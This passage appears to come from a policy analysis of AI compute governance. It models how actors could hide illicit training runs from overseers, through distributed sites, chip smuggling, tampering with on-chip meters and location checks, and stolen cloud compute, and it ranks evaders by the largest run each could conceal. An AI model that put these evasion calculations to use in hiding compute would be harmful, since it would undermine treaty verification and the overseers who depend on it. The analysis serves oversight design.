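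A rule can directly change n, the number of sites an evader needs. A colleague of the treaty's drafters at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has since proposed limiting the memory of unregistered clusters as well as their speed. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), this would force an evader to use five times as many sites. If that ratio held at 10^25 FLOP, the number of sites would rise from 34 to 170 and the chance of exposure from 29% to 82%. Lowering the registration threshold would also add sites, but *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that overseers would then have to track more small clusters and intrude on more people.

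The formula depends on assumptions that could easily be wrong, including that each site's risk of exposure is independent of the others'. Suppose there is an even chance that the overseer's methods work, giving each site a 2% risk of exposure, and an even chance that they do not work at all. The average risk per site is still 1%, but the chance of exposing a 625-site operation falls from 99.8% to about 50%, and adding sites cannot raise it further. An overseer who relies on a single kind of check is in roughly this position.

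The risk of exposure also depends on how long the operation lasts. The 34-site run takes about two years. If each site has a 0.1% chance of exposing the operation in any month, the run accumulates 816 site-months and a 56% chance of exposure. Using twice as many sites for half as long would give the same total, so on these assumptions an evader could not reduce the risk by making the run shorter or longer. In practice, a quicker run requires setting up more sites and buying more equipment, while a slower one gives investigators more time. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* predicts that some evaders would accept the longer wait.

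The most doubtful assumption is that one exposed site reveals the rest. An inspector who finds a dozen chips in an office may be unable to prove that they belong to a larger run. If only one discovery in ten leads to the other sites, then even with a 1% chance of finding each site, the chance of exposing the whole network is no higher than in the table's 0.1% column. The overseer would expect to find about six of the 625 sites, and the evader could carry on with the other 619. MIRI hopes that inspectors would find evidence at one site linking it to the others. Under this model, making every discovery lead to the whole network would help the overseer as much as becoming ten times better at finding individual sites.

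### Why a higher tier may be easier to catch

RAND's ranking is inclusive partly because stronger hackers tend to be better at hiding. An overseer of compute cannot assume that evaders with more compute are also better at hiding. An overseer that can reliably find 10,000-chip sites will probably catch a company that uses one to reach 10^26 FLOP within a year, but it may miss a start-up that reaches 10^24 FLOP in a month with 1,000 chips. A ranking by compute would put the company well above the start-up, so a system good enough for the higher tier could fail against the lower one. The order would be more reliable if both runs belonged to the same actor, because an overseer that can find an actor's 1,000-chip site will very likely find its 100,000-chip site too.

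A large actor can choose to do a small run, but it might not hide that run as well as a small actor could, because far more people watch a major cloud company than an unknown start-up. But the cloud company has a better place to hide chips, among its other chips. Baker and colleagues accept that external sensors can measure computing only approximately, and one per cent of a very large data centre is enough to break the draft treaty's ban in days. Whether size helps or hurts concealment therefore depends on which records the overseer can see, and a tier number does not include that information.

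Mistakes also have different consequences in cybersecurity and compute oversight. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* observes that a company guarding a secret against hackers may lose it through one error, whereas an overseer can keep adding checks against an evader who has to stay hidden. More skill makes each error less likely, but a larger run gives the evader more chances to make one.

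### Could a state hide a large run?

A government can make disclosure a crime, choose loyal staff and keep foreigners away from a site, advantages that no company can buy. If these help concealment more than the additional compute hurts it, the strongest states might still be the best at hiding, and the top tier could still be able to do everything the lower tiers can.

Closed territory does remove several checks. Inspectors cannot enter without permission, aircraft need access to the airspace, and the local electricity company will not hand over its records. Some aircraft carriers have reactors that could power 100,000 H100s, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, so a state might not need the public grid. Treaties have sometimes avoided places that inspectors could not reach. The 1963 nuclear test ban, according to War on the Rocks, left out underground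 tests, the kind that would have required intrusive verification.

Satellites can observe a large site, which also has to get rid of its heat and replace its broken parts. A state could try to hide the heat by building underwater, but *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that maintenance would be the main obstacle for a cluster of 100,000 H100s. A cluster that size would have almost 50 failures a day. Underground sites would be easier to maintain, and according to the study, ordinary industrial buildings would be easier still to set up. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hiding 100,000 H100s would be difficult but that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000.

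The effect of staff loyalty is harder to assess. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees make regular visits of equal length to a building controlled by the verifier, so that a government could not tell who had reported something. They doubt that even this would work against a state that divided up the work and vetted everyone involved. This is probably the best argument for treating states as a special case. A state that reduced the risk per site from 1% to 0.1% could use ten times as many sites at about the same overall risk. By the estimates above, though, going from 34 sites to 340 would only roughly triple the compute.

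A state's secrecy laws also do not bind its foreign suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a secret factory cannot yet make frontier AI chips, so a government has to buy them, take them from domestic companies or smuggle them. Each of these can leave a gap in someone else's records. In 2022, China stopped submitting systems to the Top500, a public list of the fastest supercomputers, and its companies may have become more secretive since. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) nevertheless reports that this did not reduce its dataset's coverage of China's capacity. That is only mildly reassuring, because researchers cannot count undiscovered systems.

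Other governments can also spy. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national agencies. Nuclear powers also use satellites to help look for secret weapons facilities, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Scher and colleagues borrow from this practice in their draft treaty, under which the United States and China would each run an independent verification effort based on its own intelligence services.

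A capable government can probably hide a larger run than a company can, so it should get a higher concealment score at any given size. Its score should still fall as the run grows. An overseer would therefore do better to estimate the largest run each actor could hide than to give each actor a single score for secrecy.

### Evidence from chip smuggling

The closest thing to a record of compute concealment comes from US export controls. In August 2025, federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals living in California with sending restricted Nvidia chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia from October 2022 to July 2025. On 1 October 2026, the authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, on an indictment alleging the diversion of more than $300 million worth of servers. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper that proposes a way to authorise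 chips over mobile networks, describes both cases and gives an estimate that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025.

At about $50,000 for each installed H100, $1 billion would buy a cluster of 20,000, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in under five months. The smuggled goods included cheaper chips and may have gone to many buyers, so the estimate does not show that such a cluster exists. But it suggests that export controls alone would not stop a well-funded evader from obtaining chips. The entire trade alleged in the Earthmade indictment was worth less than one month of smuggling at the estimated rate.

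In both cases, investigators used shipping and payment records to reconstruct what had happened months or years later. Such records can prove a case once someone is investigating, but they may not prompt an investigation. The first alleged scheme lasted 33 months, longer than the two years that a slow training run would take. An overseer relying on such investigations might learn where the chips had gone only after the evader had finished the model.

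Smuggling is also easier to hide than training in that a smuggler's part ends with delivery, while the buyer has to power, cool and repair the chips for months. The smuggling cases therefore provide evidence about how well purchases can be hidden, but very little about how well data centres can be.

The known smuggling cases are the ones that were detected. If larger operations are more likely to be exposed, as the model suggests, these cases will include too many large operations and too few small ones. An overseer who treated them as typical would overestimate how much the typical smuggler moves and underestimate how many smugglers there are.

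## Where hacking skill still matters

Hacking skill matters when the overseer relies on the chips themselves, or on software running on them, to report what they are doing. The evader then has to make a device report something false, or stop it from reporting without raising an alarm. The device's designers have tried to prevent this, so the evader and the overseer are in the roles of attacker and defender that RAND's levels describe. An evader who runs undeclared chips in an unmarked building needs no hacking skill, because nothing there reports to the overseer.

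The levels transfer almost unchanged, except for the starting access they assume. RAND assumes that outside attackers at OC1, OC2 and OC3 start with no access to the target, but an evader who owns the chips can study them for months and may be able to fail many times without anyone noticing. A ten-person team in that position could be more dangerous than its size and budget suggest.

### Four controls and their status

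Proposals for overseeing chips after their sale mostly combine four controls.

| Control | What it would do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip metering | Count the operations a chip performs, so that an overseer can compare the total with a threshold | Some chips have counters for debugging; tamper-resistant versions exist only as designs |
| Location verification | Check roughly where a chip is | In use in software; a US bill close to passage could require it for exported chips |
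| Time-limited licences | Slow or stop a chip unless an authority renews its permission | Designs only |
| Remote attestation | Let a chip prove to a distant party which software it is running | On sale for cloud security; not yet strong enough for a treaty |

Ansari rates on-chip metering as still needing research. The H100 already counts its operations, but its counters were meant for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a meter that an adversary wants to defeat. A purpose-built meter would take up less than 1% of the chip's area, according to one published design, but nobody has manufactured that design or tested it against physical attack.

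Attestation is further along. An H100 leaves the factory with a secret key, which it can use to sign a statement about its software. In Ansari's account, though, this did not yet work for jobs that use several chips together, and large training runs use thousands. Licensing has a commercial precedent in Intel processors with features that customers pay to unlock. Under one proposal, an AI chip with an expired licence would drop to 1% of its normal performance. The main objection is political, because whoever issues the licences could cripple another country's data centres.

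Location verification relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a challenge that only a particular chip can answer, and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the server. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) judged this feasible and fairly cheap in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, and Ansari repeats an estimate of less than $1 million over several years for a few dozen servers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) was more cautious in *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026. It expected a "non-trivial" cost and significant shortcomings, and recommended physical inspections to follow up suspicious results.

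CSET puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in, but not whether it is in a declared data centre or a warehouse across town.

Ansari cites an estimate that secure metering and licensing would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began now, they would become widespread between mid-2032 and late 2034. Ansari expects chipmaking to stay concentrated enough for a few governments to insist on such controls until between 2032 and 2036. Until the controls are widespread, an evader could use older chips that don't have them.

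### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is the American bill closest to making any of this compulsory. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* page. The vote came a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, gave the last approval needed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The Chip Security Act was not yet law on 4 December.

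The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), which Rehman (2026) quotes at length in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be a timed location check, a periodic audit of the buyer's premises or, for American companies that keep control of their chips, a periodic certificate. Companies would have to report chips whose location they could not confirm, including any evidence of tampering. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the text does not require inspections to be unannounced, so a dishonest buyer could prepare for them.

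The bill would not establish metering or licences. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause from an earlier version clarifying that the law does not require kill switches or geofencing. Even a perfect location check would show only where a chip was. A chip in its approved building could take part in a banned training run and still pass every check, and a domestic evader's chips would not be covered.

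The industry's ability to comply is less disputed than its public statements suggest. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

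On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and estimates their location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is about half a per cent of the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's count. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would begin. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the results, and CSET recommends that a certified third party run the servers for location checks to avoid this kind of conflict.

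### Ansari's three adversary tiers

Ansari argues that "tamper-proof" is the wrong security standard for these controls, because designers can keep out some adversaries and not others. Ansari therefore sets a separate standard of defence for each of three tiers of adversary.

| Tier | Who | What they could realistically do | Standard of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commercial actors avoiding licence costs or reporting duties | Exploit weaknesses in software and in the logic of the controls | Circumvention must cost more than compliance |
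| 2 | Well-resourced non-state actors in permissive jurisdictions | Also attack selected chips physically, with equipment they can buy | Circumvention must cost more than compliance |
| 3 | Nation-states with specialised semiconductor laboratories | Defeat almost any individual chip, or corrupt a whole production run | Tampering must leave evidence that inspectors can find |

Ansari thinks existing techniques, such as checking that a chip runs only software its maker has signed, could in principle deal with Tier 1 if chipmakers apply them properly. But chipmakers developed these techniques to separate customers who share a cloud server, and the techniques do little against someone who has the chip in a laboratory.

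Tier 2 requires more physical protection. One published design would spread thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip, and Ansari doubts that each circuit has room for adequate defences. A single security processor in a hardened enclosure would be easier to protect, but security would then depend entirely on that enclosure. Ansari suggests using the existing counters for now with cooperative domestic operators, and developing the enclosed processor for international verification.

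In Tier 3, the most serious threat is a state that corrupts chips during design or manufacture, as the Defense Science Board's Tier V and VI attackers can. One success could affect every chip in a production run. States could also defeat finished chips one at a time, but Ansari considers this economically implausible for thousands of chips. The proposed standard follows the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose seals and records can show that a government opened a container but cannot stop it from doing so.

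This could work even if inspectors examined only a sample of the chips. Suppose a state has tampered with 1,000 of the 10,000 chips at a declared site, and inspecting a tampered chip always reveals the tampering. If inspectors choose 30 chips at random, they have a 96% chance of finding at least one that was tampered with (1 − 0.9^30). If only 100 chips were tampered with, the chance falls to 26%, and inspectors would have to examine about 300 chips to raise it to 95%. One hundred H100s could complete 10^24 FLOP in about ten months, so enforcing a training ban with a low compute threshold would require large samples.

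The standard for the lower tiers depends on the rule being enforced as well as the hardware. Suppose beating the controls on 1,000 chips costs $10 million. A company that could comply with a reporting law for $2 million would have no reason to cheat. If the rule were a ban, and the company expected the forbidden model to earn $100 million, the same hardware would no longer deter it. Chips secure enough to enforce today's European duties could therefore be much too weak to enforce the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted.

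Ansari's tiers are based on less evidence than RAND's levels. They come from Ansari's own reading of the literature, without an expert panel to score each attack, and Ansari acknowledges that secret work may be ahead of published research.

### One flaw or ten thousand chips

The value of hacking skill depends mainly on how easily an evader can repeat a success. A flaw in the software that controls a chip usually exists in every chip running that software, so an evader who learns to exploit it can do so on all of them with almost no extra effort. An evader who physically tampers with chips has to repeat the work on each one.

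Suppose an evader pays $2.5 million for a software flaw, the top of the price range that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give for zero-days. Suppose also that physical tampering costs $10,000 per chip in labour, equipment and breakages. The tampering figure is only an illustration, because nobody has published a reliable one.

| H100s | Software flaw: total | Software flaw: per chip | Physical tampering: total | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
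|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2.5 million | $250,000 | $100,000 | 8 years |
| 10,000 | $2.5 million | $250 | $100 million | 3 days |

Physical tampering and finding a software flaw cost the same at 250 chips, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in about four months. Tampering is cheaper with fewer chips, but the evader can do little with them. An evader with many more chips has a strong incentive to look for a software flaw. Software skill therefore becomes more valuable as the evader gets more chips, and is nearly worthless to someone without any chips.

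On these assumptions, money alone would not stop a state from tampering with 10,000 chips. The chips would cost about $500 million installed, and tampering would add a fifth to that. If tampering instead cost $100,000 per chip, it would cost twice as much as the installed hardware, and smuggled chips without controls would be a better buy. Labour may limit the state more than money does. If each chip took two working days, 10,000 chips would occupy 80 people for a year, and any of them might reveal the operation.

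An overseer who discovers a software flaw can often fix it on every chip at once, so an evader who relies on a single flaw could lose the whole cluster in the middle of a run. Flaws are also easy to sell, so a state that found one could pass it to a company with no hacking skill of its own, much as the Defense Science Board feared that weaker countries would buy advanced cyber weapons.

### Stealing compute instead of hiding it

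Hackers could also get chips by taking over other people's cloud accounts or computers. To finish a run of 10^24 FLOP within 90 days, they would need to control about 320 H100s at all times. Renting that much compute would cost about $2.0 million.

The largest well-documented thefts of computing approach that sum. According to the US Department of Justice, Charles Parks of Nebraska defrauded two cloud providers of more than $3.5 million worth of computing in 2021 and used it to mine nearly $1 million worth of cryptocurrency. At today's prices, $3.5 million would rent enough H100s for 1.7×10^24 FLOP. Chips in 2021 did much less computation per dollar, so he probably obtained less than 10^24 FLOP. He got the computing by deception, which took no great technical skill.

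Mining suits thieves better than training does, because each mining machine can work alone and losing one hardly affects the others. If a stolen cloud account provided eight H100s for three days before its owner noticed the bill, thieves would need about 1,200 accounts for 10^24 FLOP. They would have to keep 40 in use at any time, replacing them as victims shut them out. A run of 10^22 FLOP, where the draft treaty's approval requirement begins, would need only 12 accounts. Theft might therefore give a group enough compute for small violations, but it is a poor way to reach the training ban's threshold and has no realistic chance of reaching 10^26 FLOP.

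Hijacked home computers are more numerous but less suitable for training large models. A hijacked network a hundredth as fast as Folding@home at its peak would need 16 months to perform 10^24 FLOP, even if every machine stayed online and no computation was wasted. Most home computers also have too little memory to train a large model efficiently, and their owners switch them off.

### What AI changes

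AI systems can now do some of the work that used to require expert hackers. In April 2026 Anthropic, citing a leap in Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability, gave access only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

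Such systems probably narrow the gaps between RAND's tiers that come from technical labour. If AI allowed ten people to do the software work of 100, an OC3 team could attempt some attacks that RAND would expect from OC4, though it would still lack OC4's state resources. The gaps would also narrow unevenly, since a model that writes an exploit cannot open a chip in a laboratory.

The effect on compute evasion is smaller. Suppose AI reduced the cost of a usable flaw from $2.5 million to $250,000. An evader who bought about $11 million of hardware for a 10^24 FLOP run lasting four and a half months would save about 17% of the combined cost of the hardware and the flaw. For a 10^26 FLOP run, with $1.1 billion of hardware, the saving would be about 0.2%. Cheaper hacking would help small evaders more than large ones, but both would still need chips to train a model.

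The cost comparison leaves out actors who previously could not have found a suitable flaw at any price. A company with 10,000 declared chips and no security specialists might now be able to defeat a meter that it could not have defeated two years ago. Overseers should expect more owners of large clusters to be able to defeat chip controls if those controls become widespread.

Chip designers can use the same AI systems to find flaws before manufacture, but they have less time than the evaders. A chip sold in 2028 may still be useful in 2033, when evaders will have much better AI to study it with. Designers can repair its software during those years, but Ansari notes that if a cryptographic method built into the hardware becomes obsolete, the owner has to replace the hardware. Controls that overseers can update would be easier to repair, but evaders would also target the update system.

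## A ranking rebuilt for compute evasion, tested on hard cases

RAND and the Defense Science Board rank attackers by what they could break into. For an overseer of compute, it is more useful to rank actors by the largest training run each could finish without the overseer's knowledge. The ranking below does this in five bands. It is an original illustration that no regulator or research group has adopted, and its concealment figures are assumptions because nobody has measured how well real actors can hide chips.

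### Five bands and the lowest-ceiling rule

Three ceilings limit a hidden run, and the lowest one decides its size:

largest hidden run = min(compute ceiling, money ceiling, concealment ceiling)

The compute ceiling is the amount of training an actor could do in a year with the chips it can obtain. One H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 1.3×10^22 FLOP in that time, so 100 of them have a ceiling of about 1.3×10^24 FLOP. The money ceiling is the largest run the actor can pay for. The concealment ceiling is the largest run the actor has at least an even chance of finishing unnoticed. Under this rule, an actor with $1 billion who can find only 100 chips ranks no higher than one with $5 million and the same number of chips.

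The choice of an even chance affects the result. Suppose an evader spreads a two-year run over small undeclared sites, each with a 1% chance of exposing the whole operation. If the evader accepts even odds of escape, it can use 68 sites, enough for more than 10^25 FLOP by the earlier estimates. If it insists on a 90% chance, it can use only ten, enough for about 4×10^24 FLOP. A cautious government and a reckless start-up with identical resources could therefore belong in different bands.

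The boundaries between the bands are the four thresholds in the draft treaty, the EU's AI Act and California's law, so an actor that moves up a band can break a rule it could not break before.

| Band | Largest hidden run | Highest threshold within reach | Rental budget | Concealment needed for a one-year run | Example | Nearest OC level by budget | Nearest DSB tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
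| 1 | Below 10^22 FLOP | None | Under $20,000 | Almost none: less than one H100's work | A hobbyist | OC1–OC2 | I |
| 2 | 10^22 to 10^24 | Draft treaty: approval and monitoring | $20,000–$2 million | Up to 80 H100s, which would fit in a shipping container | A small research group | OC3 | II–III |
| 3 | 10^24 to 10^25 | Draft treaty: ban | $2–20 million | 80–800 H100s in an ordinary commercial building | A well-funded start-up | OC4 | IV |
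| 4 | 10^25 to 10^26 | EU | $20–205 million | 800–8,000 H100s, at a site with large cooling equipment or inside a bigger lawful one | A large AI company | OC5 | V |
| 5 | 10^26 and above | California | Over $205 million | More than 8,000 H100s, close to the size that satellites can reliably find | A state-backed programme | OC5 | VI |

The budgets assume that chips are rented at $2.95 per H100-hour, and an actor who already owns the chips might pay a tenth as much. The Board defined its tiers by method, so the last column is only a judgement about which hackers have a comparable organisation behind them. RAND's top level is too broad to help much, since it covers part of band 3, all of band 4 and the lower end of band 5.

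### Six actors under both rankings

The next table applies the rule to six actors that are hard to place. Their chip counts and budgets are illustrative round numbers. The cyber levels describe the hacking operation each actor could probably mount if it tried.

| Actor | OC level; DSB tier | Compute ceiling (FLOP) | Money ceiling | Concealment ceiling | Band | Binding limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
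| State under export controls, with smuggled chips | OC5; VI | 6.3×10^25 | 2.5×10^26 | 1.3×10^26 | 4 | Compute |
| Criminal group with strong hackers | OC3; IV | 2.0×10^23 | 4.9×10^23 | 1.3×10^24 | 2 | Compute |
| Large AI company hiding one run among lawful ones | OC3; IV | 6.3×10^27 | Not limiting | 6.3×10^25 | 4 | Concealment |
| Wealthy individual | OC1 by skill, OC5 by budget; I | 2.5×10^25 | 1.3×10^26 | 6.3×10^24 | 3 | Concealment |
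| Volunteer network with no single operator | OC2; II | 7.6×10^25 at most | Not limiting | 8.6×10^23 | 2 | Concealment |
| Private firm acting for a state | OC4–OC5; V–VI | 3.8×10^26 | 5.0×10^26 | 1.3×10^26 | 5 | Concealment |

### Actors who run out of chips

The state in the table has collected 5,000 smuggled H100s. That is a quarter of what smuggling could supply in three months, if the estimate of $1 billion for that period is right. Its $1 billion budget would pay for 20,000 installed chips, and it has enough closed territory to hide a site with 10,000 chips. The chip supply is the tightest of the three limits, so it keeps the state in band 4.

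The state could reach band 5 with about 8,000 chips. It might smuggle the other 3,000, or already have them from before the controls began. If it is a leading cyber power, RAND and the Board would put it at the top of their scales with or without those chips. An overseer who relied on the cyber tier would therefore miss the change that puts a run of 10^26 FLOP within the state's reach.

The criminal group has the opposite mix of skill and size. Murray and colleagues model a syndicate of about ten people with $1 million, which specialises in breaking in through public-facing web applications. It can leave malware development, ransom negotiation and money laundering to the operator of a ransomware service. The draft treaty lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s unregistered. With that many, the group could perform 2×10^23 FLOP in a year, a fifth of the amount that breaks the treaty's ban. It could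 probably hide several times as many chips, so secrecy is not what limits it.

Stealing a model would also serve the group much better than training one. In 2024 RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens, the pieces of words that a model processes. At that price, $1 million would pay for about 150 billion words from a stolen model. The OC3 rating is therefore a reasonable warning to a company that guards model weights, but it greatly overstates what the group could train. The group might still matter to an overseer of compute, because it could sell a flaw in chip controls to somebody with 10,000 chips.

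### Actors who run out of cover

The large AI company has 500,000 H100s' worth of chips and could pass 10^26 FLOP in about six days if it used them all. It cannot do so secretly, because the overseer has some record of what most of them are doing. But if those records are accurate only to within 1%, the company could hide its use of about 5,000 chips within the margin of error, enough for a secret run the same size as the smuggling state's.

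More accurate records would shrink that run, but an error of 0.1% would still leave room for 500 chips and put the company in band 3. To keep the run below the size the treaty bans, the overseer would have to account for all but 79 of the 500,000 chips, an error of less than 0.02%. For that, the overseer would need evidence besides external sensors, such as reports from staff. Unless the overseer relies on meters inside the chips, the company's OC level barely affects how much computing it could hide.

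RAND's scale has no clear place for a wealthy individual with $500 million and no technical skill, whose budget fits OC5 but whose skill fits OC1. The money would buy 10,000 installed H100s, but a buyer with no history in the business could perhaps get only 2,000. The need for secrecy lowers the number further, because the individual has no lawful cluster in which to hide the chips and no secrecy laws to silence builders and suppliers. The table uses an assumed maximum of 500 chips hidden for a year, which gives a run of 6.3×10^24 FLOP.

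Heim and Pilz argue in Transformer that chips, money and suitable sites are too scarce to build large data centres secretly, which supports a low concealment ceiling for anyone outside the big technology companies. Splitting the work among smaller buildings would require fibre-optic cables, and installing them is also easy to see. The cable argument is weaker for low-communication training, but it still applies to an individual who wants to train as efficiently as the leading companies.

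Volunteers can assemble more chips than most rich people can buy. Folding@home had about 280,000 graphics chips at its peak, along with 4.8 million ordinary processors. Running at that speed for a year, a network would perform 7.6×10^25 FLOP, although Kryś and colleagues warn that AI training is very different work from simulating proteins. But that many volunteers could not keep the project secret. If each had a 1% chance of revealing it, the largest group with even odds of secrecy would have 68 members. Even if every member contributed a whole H100, they would reach only 8.6×10^23 FLOP in a year. Folding@home's graphics chips were, on average, roughly a hundredth as fast as an H100, so 68 of its typical volunteers would have been in band 1.

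An open network could train a much larger model without hiding anything, which would be defiance rather than evasion. The overseer would know about the run but might find nobody to fine or order to stop. A ranking based on secrecy cannot represent an actor that is hard to stop for some other reason, so a low band could mislead the overseer into thinking there was little to worry about. In mid-2025 this was still a future problem. Kryś and colleagues found that no training network had become fully decentralised. Most still relied on a central server to combine the updates or on an organisation to assign the work, and an overseer could approach whoever ran it.

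The private firm is the only one of the six that rises in both rankings together. Suppose it is a cloud company with 3,000 chips that could spare 300 for a secret run, which would put it in band 3 on its own. A government then gives it $2 billion, helps it obtain another 27,000 chips and protects it with secrecy laws. The firm moves to band 5, and concealment becomes the limit because a site of more than 10,000 chips is likely to attract attention. The Defense Science Board's proxies can rise in the same way, but a government can give them hacking tools without leaving a public trace. The firm's extra chips are harder to hide because making, buying and powering them can leave traces, so the overseer might notice them before it suspected that a government was involved.

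Most of these results are close to the edge of a band, so doubling or halving the binding ceiling would change the band of every actor except the criminal group. The binding limit is much more stable and would stay the same for five of the six actors. For the state, doubling the number of smuggled chips would leave compute and concealment tied. An overseer with only rough estimates can therefore be more confident about what limits an actor than about which band the actor is in.

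### The case for a single number

RAND defends its levels as part of a shared language between AI developers and policymakers. General security standards, including the US government's Cybersecurity Framework, have moved away from fixed levels and now let each organisation define its own requirements. RAND accepts that this helps organisations fit security to their needs, but without common reference points they can reach very different ideas of what robust security means. That may be acceptable when a company risks only its own money, but RAND thinks it is a problem when the rest of society also depends on the company's security.

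If a parliament asked whether a new compute inspectorate could enforce a training ban, "it can stop everyone up to band 3" would be a crude answer, but more useful than one that relied on undefined terms. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, surveyed AI developers' safety policies and found references to "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" actors with no definition of either term. Two companies could use the same words, test their models against quite different people and appear to have measured the same risk.

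A profile with several scores can also be confusing if everyone designs their own. Zhang gives the example of ratings for companies' environmental and social conduct, where correlations between six major agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. Differences in which attributes the agencies assessed accounted for 38% of the divergence. Overseers in Washington, Brussels and Beijing could disagree in the same way if one scored evaders on staff loyalty, another on access to electricity and a third on neither.

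RAND also has a practical answer to the complaint that OC3 groups very different attackers together. Its benchmark for the matching security level combines the measures needed against all of them. An overseer could do the same for band 4 by applying every check that would work against either a smuggling state or a large AI company.

### The case for a profile

An overseer can shrink an evader's largest hidden run only by tightening the limit that constrains it. The state and the AI company are both in band 4, and both could complete a hidden run of 6.3×10^25 FLOP. If the overseer halved the state's budget, the state could still afford twice as many chips as it can find, so its largest run would stay the same. If customs officers halved its supply of smuggled chips, the run would also halve. Better customs work wouldn't stop the AI company, which bought its chips openly and already has them,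 but more accurate records of how it uses them would help.

RAND's combined approach to OC3 would cover both actors but would cost more. A developer that adopts RAND's measures decides whether protecting its own weights is worth the expense. But an overseer who applied every band 4 check to everyone would put most of the cost on honest companies and send inspectors to places where they had little chance of finding anything.

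Zhang proposes a profile for the related task of deciding which malicious users a developer should consider before releasing a model's weights. Zhang scores six attributes separately: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. A small group of home-grown extremists, for example, might have little money or infrastructure but a good deal of knowledge and patience. Zhang insists that no single score should decide the overall risk.

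That principle is the reverse of the lowest-ceiling rule, and the two problems probably need different rules. Someone who misuses a finished model may be able to make up for a lack of money with knowledge or time. Better methods can reduce the number of chips needed to train a model, but no amount of skill will make 100 H100s perform 10^25 FLOP in a year, so a single shortage can determine the size of a run. Skill affects how good the model is, which the bands do not measure.

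Profiles that score three limits in five bands allow 125 combinations, and the overseer would need evidence about all three limits for every actor. A reasonable compromise is to keep the band and add the binding limit, so that the state becomes "4, compute" and the AI company "4, concealment". This gives 15 possible labels, which officials could learn quickly, and each label suggests where to look. It would still hide cases where a second limit is almost as tight as the binding one. An overseer who cut off the state's chips and ignored the other two limits might be unprepared if the state found a new supplier.

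Zhang also recommends writing the profile before testing begins, much as medical researchers publish an analysis plan before a trial. Overseers could adopt this practice with any ranking. A company testing a new power-monitoring system would first have to state which evader it was testing against, such as a cloud customer with 500 chips or an operator with 5,000. It could not then show that the system worked against the customer and advertise it as a defence against the operator.

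### Ranking routes instead of actors

Another way to organise the problem comes from nuclear inspection, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asks how a state could obtain material for a bomb. The IAEA (2014) defines acquisition path analysis as a structured analysis of every technically plausible route to such material. Analysts break each route into steps, then set an objective for detecting each step. They do not judge whether the state intends to follow any of the routes.

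In one of the agency's examples, a state has a declared plant that processes uranium and a declared research reactor. It could divert uranium from the plant, make it into targets at a secret site, irradiate the targets in the reactor and separate the resulting plutonium at another secret site. Inspectors would aim to detect all four steps, but regular visits to the declared sites would cover only the diversion and the irradiation.

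The agency's broader aims apply well to compute. In most states it tries to detect the diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared facilities, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. A compute overseer would look for chips that leave a declared data centre, forbidden runs inside one, and unregistered clusters elsewhere. The AI company would probably use its own declared data centre, while the state with smuggled chips would need an unregistered one.

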